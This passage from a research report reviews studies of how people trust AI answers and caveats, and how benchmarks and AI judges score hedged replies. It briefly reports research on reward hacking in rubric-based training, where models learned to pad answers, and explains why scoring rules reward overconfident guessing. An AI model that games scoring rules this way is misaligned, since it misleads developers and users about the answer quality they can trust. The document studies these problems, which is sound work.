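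Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the self-contradicting wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. A visible contradiction thus worked somewhat like a specific caveat. But Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions experimentally, and there were only three, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

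Readers also judge advice by whether it sounds right. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 Americans health advice that either matched common expectations or was accurate but went against them. People found the intuitive advice more credible, and its intuitiveness mattered about as much as whether the advice supposedly came from a nurse or an AI. The man with the sore back expects to hear that "ibuprofen is fine for most people", which gives that sentence an advantage over any caveat beside it.

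### A chatty manner

People find false claims more believable when a chatbot presents them in a more conversational style, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry's (2026) report for Penn State. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one prompt from a list and got back false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

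Liao and Sundar also varied what came with the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. One of them had to click it before going on, and the other could choose to. A fourth group got only the answer. The icon alone did not lower trust. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it, and trust fell only among those who clicked.

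People who chose to click may have already been more suspicious, which would exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but McVerry gives no separate figure for it. Every answer was also false, so the experiment can't show whether a check would restore confidence in a true one. Still, the contrast between the icon and the button matches Skitka's result with "Verify", in that people ignored a reminder to check but many used a check that was one click away.

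### Dependence on a helpful machine

Someone who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust the next one, but may stop checking. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) call this learned dependency in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, and studied it with 338 students and then 563 online workers. Participants first answered questions about how much they depended on AI tools. Later they saw a patient's discharge instructions next to GPT-4o's version, which was either faithful or wrong in several places, and rated how much they trusted the AI.

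In the second experiment, people of average dependency trusted the faithful version more than the false one by 0.20 points on a five-point scale. That gap shrank by 0.46 points for each extra point of dependency. By this estimate, someone about 0.4 points above average in dependency would trust the two versions equally, even with the original text there to check them against.

Bold type had no significant effect on trust in either experiment, and there was no sign that it helped the more dependent readers. In the second experiment, the researchers put all six altered details in bold for some readers, who then only had to compare those six details with the original.

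Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned the accuracy and the bold type, but not the dependency. They did not give anyone good early answers to see whether dependence followed, so the central result is a correlation. The questionnaires could produce some of that correlation, because a person who tends to agree with survey statements will look highly dependent and will also rate both versions as trustworthy. In the first experiment, the dependency and trust scales overlapped so much that the researchers could not show the two scales measured different things.

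In other experiments, researchers have deliberately built up participants' trust in the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

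| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the experts were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the figures compare how people did with right advice and with wrong advice, but not with no advice. The study also had no group whose early suggestions were unreliable, so the reliable suggestions on the first ten mammograms may have made no difference. The 1993 engine experiment is still better evidence that steady performance makes people less vigilant, because it directly compared steady with changing reliability.

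A chatbot is more like the steady machine. It may answer questions about recipes, train times and grammar correctly for weeks before the man asks about ibuprofen, but he can't judge from those answers how well it handles drug interactions.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes time and usually finds no problem. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, although every source was real and relevant. Overall, participants opened at least one link in only 26% of the answers that had links. In a smaller study where people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate was 64%. Being watched probably explains some of that gap.

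People who clicked spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 for those who did not. They were right on 37.0% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24.2%, and on 81.7% of those it got right, compared with 74.8%. More careful people may have clicked more, so the links may not explain all of the difference. If they do, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, clicking on 100 answers would take an extra 103 minutes and produce between seven and eight more correct decisions. That is one for every 14 minutes of reading, which is worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a pub quiz.

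People seem to weigh how hard an AI's answer is to check when deciding whether to rely on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone, and otherwise tended not to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also cites evidence that clinicians defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

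Some of what looks like automation bias is a sensible way to save effort. It goes wrong when people save effort the same way on every question. Skitka's students could have checked a direction with a glance, and many didn't, so the effort of checking can't be the only reason people don't check.

### Disclosure that makes advice worse

A warning can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they got a suggestion from an adviser who had studied it up close. Advisers who were paid for the estimator's accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Suggestions from advisers who were paid for high estimates averaged about $20 when estimators didn't know about the arrangement and about $24 when they were told.

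Estimators who knew about the advisers' conflict of interest discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know about it. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned.

Later experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found a second problem. People trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. They felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later, or when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

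Other researchers have been less pessimistic about disclosure. Church and Kuang reported in 2009 that it worked better when people could penalize a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to reject the conflict if they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. Disclosure thus seems to backfire mainly when advisers cannot avoid the conflict and face no consequences.

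Very little of this applies to notices such as "AI can make mistakes". A chatbot does not start exaggerating because its answer carries a disclaimer, and users have nobody to offend by ignoring the answer, although a very friendly chatbot might make some feel awkward about it. The closer parallel is with the developer, who might plausibly feel less obliged to fix errors once the notice is up, but these experiments did not test that. For readers, the more relevant risk is that some take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

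### Making people think first

If people skip checking an AI's answer even when they know better, one response is to design the task to make them think, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide on their own before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

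These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer can make people more careful, but also more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Bo and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they hid the AI's answer.

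Most reliance experiments have all participants answer the question themselves before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, so there may be less overreliance left for a caveat to reduce.

Making readers think about every answer would waste a lot of effort on answers that are right. A specific caveat could direct that effort to the answers that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 72 AI-trained physicians. The set-up resembled the earlier Pakistani trial, with six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models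 of different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results for caveats, because the participants were professionals, half of the advice was sound, and the outcome was the quality of their reasoning, not just their suspicion. The interval is wide, so the true gain could be small. Qazi and colleagues also gave both cues together, so the benchmark figure may have added nothing. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a chatbot makes by itself, because similar models may make the same errors.

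Telling people where a system tends to fail helps them focus their effort there, without a rating for every answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), with 225 people who spotted fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. People who saw the descriptions caught more of the AI's errors and relied on it more where it was accurate.

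A notice that the chatbot often overlooks kidney disease would take the man a few seconds to read, much less than the minute that people in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent on links. The developer would have more work to do, because it would have to find the pattern, confirm that it is real and describe it in words a patient can use. It would also have to check the pattern again with each new version of the model, since a notice about a weakness it had already fixed would send people to the pharmacist unnecessarily.

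## How do current evaluations score a hedged answer?

Developers use evaluations, which are sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers, to find a model's weaknesses, compare models, and guide training. If answers earn no credit for expressing doubt when it is warranted, developers have little reason to train a chatbot to express it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a bridge opened. The right answer is 1914, but the chatbot replies, "It is probably 1912, though I am not certain." The table shows how five methods would score that reply, as well as a flat "1912" and "I don't know", if the model is 60% confident in 1912.

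| Scoring method | "1912" | "It is probably 1912, though I am not certain" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a caveat | No credit | Full credit | Depends on the definition |
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, incorrect or not attempted | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Penalty for errors, with a 75% confidence target | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Match between wording and the model's confidence | 0.6 | Up to 1 | Left out |

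Only two of the five methods distinguish the hedged reply from the unhedged one. The table leaves out health evaluations because their scores depend on criteria that physicians write for particular kinds of questions.

### Looking for a caveat

Presence scoring gives an answer credit if its text contains a caveat. The simplest version searches for set phrases such as "not certain", much as one of the disclaimer audits did. This takes little effort, but the search would miss "don't hold me to 1912" and would wrongly count "I'm not certain why people argue about this, since it was 1912".

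An AI judge makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had a small Gemini model pick out phrases that express uncertainty, then checked 300 samples by hand. In those samples, about 97% of the phrases the model picked did express uncertainty, and it missed none.

The meaning of a presence score is much less clear. The bridge answer gets full credit whether the correct year is 1912 or 1914. A chatbot that added "though I am not certain" to every answer would get a perfect score, even though the phrase would then be only a general notice.

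A yes-or-no score also ignores how much doubt a hedge expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) make this objection to earlier research that classed a claim as decisive or not by whether it was hedged. That rule treats "almost certainly 1912" and "1912, but that's a wild guess" as equally uncertain.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

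Factual benchmarks mostly test whether the model knows the answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, many of them obscure, each with a single right answer. An AI grader compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

These rules mark wrong answers, including the bridge answer, as incorrect even when they are hedged. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reuses the grading instructions, which class wrong statements with "some hedging" as incorrect and give "although i'm not sure, i think" as an example of such hedging.

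Hedging doesn't lower the score of a correct answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of the benchmark from Google researchers, includes revised grading instructions. One of their examples of a correct reply, to a question about Barack Obama's children, is "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure". This is a sensible way to test what a model knows, but it can't show whether the model doubts its correct answers.

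A model can avoid being marked incorrect by not committing to a specific answer. "Either 1912 or 1914, I'm not sure which" counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues clarified this rule so that models could not gain by listing several guesses. They also class "around 100k" as not attempted when the right number is 120,000. If a grader treated years the same way, a wrong answer of "around 1912" would count as not attempted, while "probably 1912" would be marked incorrect.

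Haas and colleagues report a "hedged" rate for each model, which is the share of questions the model did not attempt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later factuality benchmark, likewise defines its "hedging rate" as the percentage not attempted. Both rates measure what this report calls abstention, so the bridge answer, which has two hedges in one sentence, would not count toward either.

The results show how much abstaining affects a model's rank. These models are more than a year old, but the same arithmetic would apply to newer ones.

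| Model | Correct, of all questions | Attempted | Correct, of those attempted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% | 24.6 |

When Claude Opus 4 answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5. It gave wrong answers to about 16% of all questions, compared with 44% for GPT-5. But its F1 score, the main result, was little more than half of GPT-5's.

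The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracy columns, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. With both shares written as fractions of all questions, it simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × share correct / (1 + share attempted)

An extra guess raises the top of this fraction if it is right and raises the bottom either way. Guessing therefore improves the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. That threshold is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for Claude Opus 4. The score discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are more likely wrong than right, and weaker models gain more from guessing.

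*The FACTS Leaderboard* ranks models by plain accuracy, which encourages guessing even more. It also reports accuracy on attempted questions, and notes that this measure discourages guessing. A model could maximise it by answering only the question it was surest of. A fourth grade, "unknown", applies when the grader can't decide whether a reply matches the reference, not when the model is unsure.

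Other researchers have adapted SimpleQA's instructions, so the same hedge can be graded differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the grader to "ignore any explanation or linguistic cues" and to count even random guesses as attempts. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) treats a reply as committing to an answer if it expresses doubt and then gives that answer. The bridge answer is a wrong attempt under either rule.

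*Cortex* (2026) is less clear about how to score a hedged answer. Its "not attempted" label covers "I don't know" replies, refusals and answers that are too vague, and the paper describes the label as including uncertainty. One grader might mark "probably 1912, though I am not certain" incorrect because it names the wrong year, and another might mark it not attempted. If the bridge had opened in 1912, the model could lose credit for a correct answer because of the hedge.

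A grader can also give the same reply different grades on different runs. Haas and colleagues ran the original SimpleQA grader ten times on each reply, with settings that made its output more variable, and read the replies with the most inconsistent grades. Hedges and soft refusals were one of the recurring patterns. A small change in a model's measured abstention rate may therefore come from the grader.

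### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring rules like these help keep models overconfident. They start with the most common rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

Suppose an evaluation gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns an expected p points, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so a model optimized only for its score should never abstain.

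Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a scale from 1 to 10, and they think it may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They doubt that another specialised test of hallucinations would help much, because a model that abstained when unsure would do well on that test but score worse on most of the others.

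Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. The evaluator chooses a confidence target t, such as 0.75, and states it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p then expects to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering helps the model's score only when its confidence is above the target.

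The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper gives 2, but this doesn't match the formula), and 9 points at 0.9. If the model has 60% confidence in 1912, answering would gain it an average of 0.2 points at the 0.5 target and lose it an average of 0.6 points at the 0.75 target, so it should give the year at 0.5 and abstain at 0.75.

Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA Verified results changes the models' ranking. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 12 points per 100 questions, GPT-5 about 7 and Claude Opus 4 about 3. With a penalty of 3, Claude Opus 4 scores about −30 and the other two score between −75 and −80, so answering "I don't know" to every question would score higher than all three. But the models were not told about a penalty, and they might have abstained more often if they had been.

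Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one may differ only in how serious they assume an error is. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the use and the user. A wrong opening date may matter little in a conversation but a lot in a guidebook. Even if the number is arbitrary, stating it at least gives every model the same scoring rule.

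Models can follow such a target to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 27B. With no stated target, the model usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. With a target, it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have, which made it somewhat too cautious.

The penalty encourages models to abstain, but not to hedge. At the 0.75 target, "1912" and "It is probably 1912, though I am not certain" both lose 3 points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question, and that their scheme covers only the decision whether to answer. In the case of the man with the sore back, an evaluation like this could reward a chatbot for declining to say whether ibuprofen is safe, but not for saying that it is safe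 unless he has kidney trouble.

### What health rubrics reward

Health evaluations are better suited to conditional answers like that. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations and a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring and use it to test Dr. Info, a clinical assistant made by their own company. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is:

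score = points for all the criteria met / total points for the positive criteria

The benchmark sets any result below 0 to 0. One of its seven themes, "responding under uncertainty", covers whether a model expresses doubt when the situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. The benchmark's accuracy criteria also include "appropriately signaling uncertainty when evidence is unclear or evolving".

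In one of the worked examples, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. The rubric offers 5 points for "appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas" and 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice. Dr. Info receives all 10 points for replying that it cannot give a diagnosis, listing some possible causes and advising the user to see a professional.

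If a rubric like this offered 5 points for giving the right year the bridge opened and 5 for hedging, the wrong answer "It is probably 1912, though I am not certain" would score 0.5, the same as the correct but unhedged "1914". A careful rubric writer would avoid this by not asking for a hedge, because the opening year is known and only the model is unsure of it.

HealthBench's criteria give credit for expressing doubt when the medical evidence is weak or the patient has left something out, which physicians can judge by reading the conversation. But physicians can't tell from the conversation whether a model is guessing about a settled fact, such as the maximum dose of a drug. A model that hedged every answer it was unsure of on settled facts might therefore get no credit for doing so.

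The best criteria specify which claim the answer should express doubt about. In a case from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which uses rubric scores to train a medical model, a user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric deducts 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as other antidepressants and awards 7 for discussing the trial evidence "while preserving uncertainty about treatment effects". Adding "I'm not certain" alone would not earn those 7 points. The original model made the false comparison, but the trained one avoided it and met the uncertainty criterion.

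In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) also try to separate useful doubt from routine caution. Their rubric has a five-point scale for how well an answer expresses uncertainty, and generic advice to consult a doctor earns only a 2. They have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

Physicians agree fairly well about the hedging criteria in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians marked criteria as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases in the hedging theme, the lowest rate of the seven themes, compared with 30.0% in the theme on asking for missing details. Nearly all cases had only two physicians, so a disagreement usually means one vote each way.

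Disagreement also depended on the source of the uncertainty. It was 13.2% when the question contained no uncertainty and 13.4% when medical knowledge itself was uncertain, but 28.0% when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. The kidney hedge concerns missing information, so physicians may find it harder to agree on how well a chatbot handled his question than on how well it described an unsettled medical debate.

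HealthBench normally uses an AI grader, GPT-4.1, which agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Its F1 score against their judgements is 0.709, out of a maximum of 1. Newer health benchmarks involve more human review. At least three physicians adjudicated every example in OpenAI's later benchmark for clinicians, according to OpenMFM's review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

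Training on rubrics creates another problem, because adding something is usually easier than leaving the right things out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as about the presence of something and 22.5% as about its absence. In the paper's main training runs, models learned to write more complete answers, but another AI judge, which did not use the rubrics, eventually chose the untrained model's answers over theirs for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. The paper does not single out caveats, but they are among the easiest things for a model to add.

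### Whether the words match the model's confidence

Some researchers compare a hedge with the model's own confidence and leave the truth out of it. Yona and colleagues call this faithfulness. They first have an AI judge estimate the decisiveness of each claim, defined as the probability a reader would give it from the wording of the answer alone. They then ask the model the same question 20 more times and count how many replies contradict the original. For a single claim:

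confidence = 1 − share of the new replies that contradict the claim

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose 8 of the 20 new replies about the bridge give a year other than 1912. The model's confidence in 1912 is then 0.6. If the judge estimates that "probably 1912, though I am not certain" would leave a reader about 60% sure, that answer gets the maximum score of 1. An unhedged "1912" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores only 0.6. The bridge actually opened in 1914, but the score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

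The measure ignores whether an answer is true, so it can penalise a warranted hedge. If the model gave 1912 all 20 times, its confidence would be 1, and the hedged answer would score only 0.6. An unhedged answer would score higher, even if 1912 were wrong. Comparing repeated answers can reveal inconsistency, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Yona and colleagues compare models by dividing answers into ten bands of confidence and weighting each band equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its score in each band equals its confidence there. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, on two sets of factual questions. With ordinary instructions, the models did not hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.60. The models often hedged when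 they were confident and sounded sure when they were not.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with ordinary instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 when the researchers chose the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. More elaborate prompts, which ask a model to reflect on how sure it is, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. People preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time.

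Making a model's confidence estimates more accurate doesn't necessarily make its wording more faithful, and could make it less so. Liu and colleagues tried several calibration methods, one of which lowered GPT-4o Mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.13 on a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. That is far worse than if the model had always sounded certain.

The results also depend heavily on the AI judge. Yona and colleagues found that their judge's estimates generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret hedging phrases. But when Liu and colleagues tested that scoring set-up on 300 short answers, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.21. Their own version reached 0.67, which still leaves more than half of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

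Models may use hedges consistently, but to express different levels of confidence than people would. If a chatbot said "probably" whenever it was 90% confident and "I think" whenever it was 60% confident, an attentive user could learn what each phrase meant. Liu and Cohan tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence over all sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences.

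On the same kind of task, the predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different kind of task, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. So a user who had learned what "probably" means from a chatbot's history answers could be misled by the same word in its health answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error, but it used nearly all its phrases at similar levels of confidence, which makes prediction easy and the phrases uninformative.

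Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B distinguish fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but much less consistently between one hedge and another. Most models seemed to rank their phrases in much the same order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from "no hedge", which Liu and Cohan had included as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

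Their method also excludes some natural ways of expressing doubt. They told models to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence and discarded any sentence with more. The bridge answer contains both "probably" and "I am not certain", so they would probably have discarded it.

### AI judges that mark down doubt

Nearly all of these methods use an AI model as the judge, and a hedge can influence a judge that is supposed to ignore it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers to 2,000 factual questions, with three versions of each answer: one with a phrase expressing confidence, one with a phrase expressing doubt and one with neither. The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct, so the added phrase should have made no difference.

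The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Of the five judges, all but GPT-4 Turbo rejected more correct answers when the answers contained a hedge. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, rejected about one in four, compared with one in 14 without the hedge. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, 88.6% instead of 82.1%. This looks more like a bias against hedging than an improvement in judgement. The bias would make GPT-4o more likely to reject the bridge answer, which is wrong, but also more likely to reject the same words if the bridge really had opened in 1912.

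The bias can reverse a comparison between two models. As a judge, Llama 3 70B picked GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. With hedges added to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%. A developer using this judge to choose between versions of a chatbot would probably have picked the one that hedged less, even if it was worse in other ways.

All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. The larger of the two Llama models was much less affected than the smaller one, so today's judges may do better, but GPT-4o's result shows that general ability doesn't guarantee this. Developers can easily check their own judge by adding hedges to answers they know are correct and seeing whether the grades change.

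People did not show the same bias when they did the judges' task. Nine annotators graded 100 answers in each of the three versions, and their accuracy was 87.3% without a hedge and 87.0% with one. Human raters disfavour hedges in preference data, but these annotators were given the right answer and only checked for a match.

### Where readers come in

None of these methods measures what a reader noticed, believed or did after seeing the answer. Faithfulness comes closest, because Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the belief a reader would form. But an AI judge estimates that belief, and the people whose ratings were used as a check had been asked to rate the wording itself, so they were unlikely to overlook a hedge.

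Unlike patients, the physicians who grade HealthBench answers follow a criterion that requires them to look for a hedge, and they have enough medical knowledge to judge whether it belongs there. The people who preferred *MetaFaith*'s answers were comparing two versions, so their choices can't show whether a patient who saw only one would trust it too much.

Most of these scores therefore don't depend on where a caveat appears. Suppose a developer moved "I am not certain" from beside the year to the end of a page about the bridge's history. Many readers would stop long before they reached it, but a presence score and a SimpleQA grade would stay the same. So would the faithfulness score, as long as the judge still connected the hedge with the year.

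## How could an evaluation score a caveat that is present but does not work?

Reader-based scoring gives a caveat credit only if it improves readers' beliefs or decisions. For example, if "I am not certain" comes at the end of a long page about a bridge, an evaluator can find out whether people miss it only by giving them the page and checking what they believe or do afterwards.

### Grading the reader's belief

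Suppose someone reads the page and then says how likely it is that the bridge opened in 1912. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, grades that reply:

Brier score = (reader's probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Reader's probability that the answer is right | Score if it is wrong | Score if it is right |
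|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The bridge opened in 1914, so a reader who misses the caveat and stays 90% sure scores 0.81, while one who notices it and drops to 40% scores 0.16.

The last column shows what the same caveat costs when the answer is right. If a share q of such answers are right, a reader who always gives the probability p will average:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

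The second part depends only on how often the answers are right, so no wording can change it. The first part is zero when p equals q, so readers score best by giving the true rate. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. A caveat that lowers readers' estimates from 0.9 to 0.4 improves their average score only if fewer than 65% of the answers it appears on are right, because 0.65 is halfway between the two estimates.

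Calibration alone is a weaker test. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 answers were right, so a reader who is 80% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are wrong. His Brier score is 0.16. Another reader uses the specific caveat and is 40% sure of the 25 answers that have it and 93% sure of the rest. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is better, at 0.107. A reader who is 90% sure of every answer scores 0.17, and a general notice could improve his score by at most 0.01, by lowering his confidence to 80%.

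### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-developed version of this idea. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the probabilities that reader gives after reading the model's text match how often the answers are right. By this definition, the same text could be calibrated for a doctor but not for her patient.

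In an example from Band and colleagues, a doctor reads a note written by an AI, estimates which condition the patient has, and chooses a treatment. Ideally the model would learn from how well the treatment worked, but it is hard to trace a real decision back to the text that influenced it, so they reward the model when the reader makes good forecasts. This is a reasonable substitute because someone with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate how well each choice will turn out on average.

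The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two steps. First, the model wrote eight paragraphs on each topic, and Claude 2 merged them into one, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If six of the eight paragraphs said that the bridge opened in 1912, the merged one might call this about 75% likely. They then trained the model to write such paragraphs in a single attempt.

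In the second step, the model wrote a paragraph and a simulated reader used it to answer a related trivia question. The simulated reader consisted of two models trained to imitate Claude 2. One listed the answers the paragraph suggested, and the other assigned each answer a probability. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The logarithm is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score.

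Band and colleagues then tested the paragraphs on people, using trivia questions.

| Training | Reader's top answer was right | Reader's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First step | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers of the fully trained model were about as accurate as readers of the model trained only for accuracy, but much better calibrated. The benefit partly carried over to other subjects. With simulated readers, calibration error fell from 0.601 to 0.266 on biographies and from 0.620 to 0.342 on biomedical questions. An error of 0.342 is still large. It means confidence and accuracy differed by about 34 percentage points on average.

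The human test shows that careful readers can use such hedges, but not that ordinary readers would notice them. The researchers screened 117 people, gave a longer test to the 32 who read a sample as expected, and kept the best 15. They later dropped five whose readings stopped agreeing with Claude's. They also told readers to take the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. A literal reader is completely sure of anything stated without a hedge, which is why the accuracy-only model's calibration error, 0.404, equals its share of wrong answers. Ordinary readers would have doubted some of those claims even without hedges, so the hedges would probably help them less.

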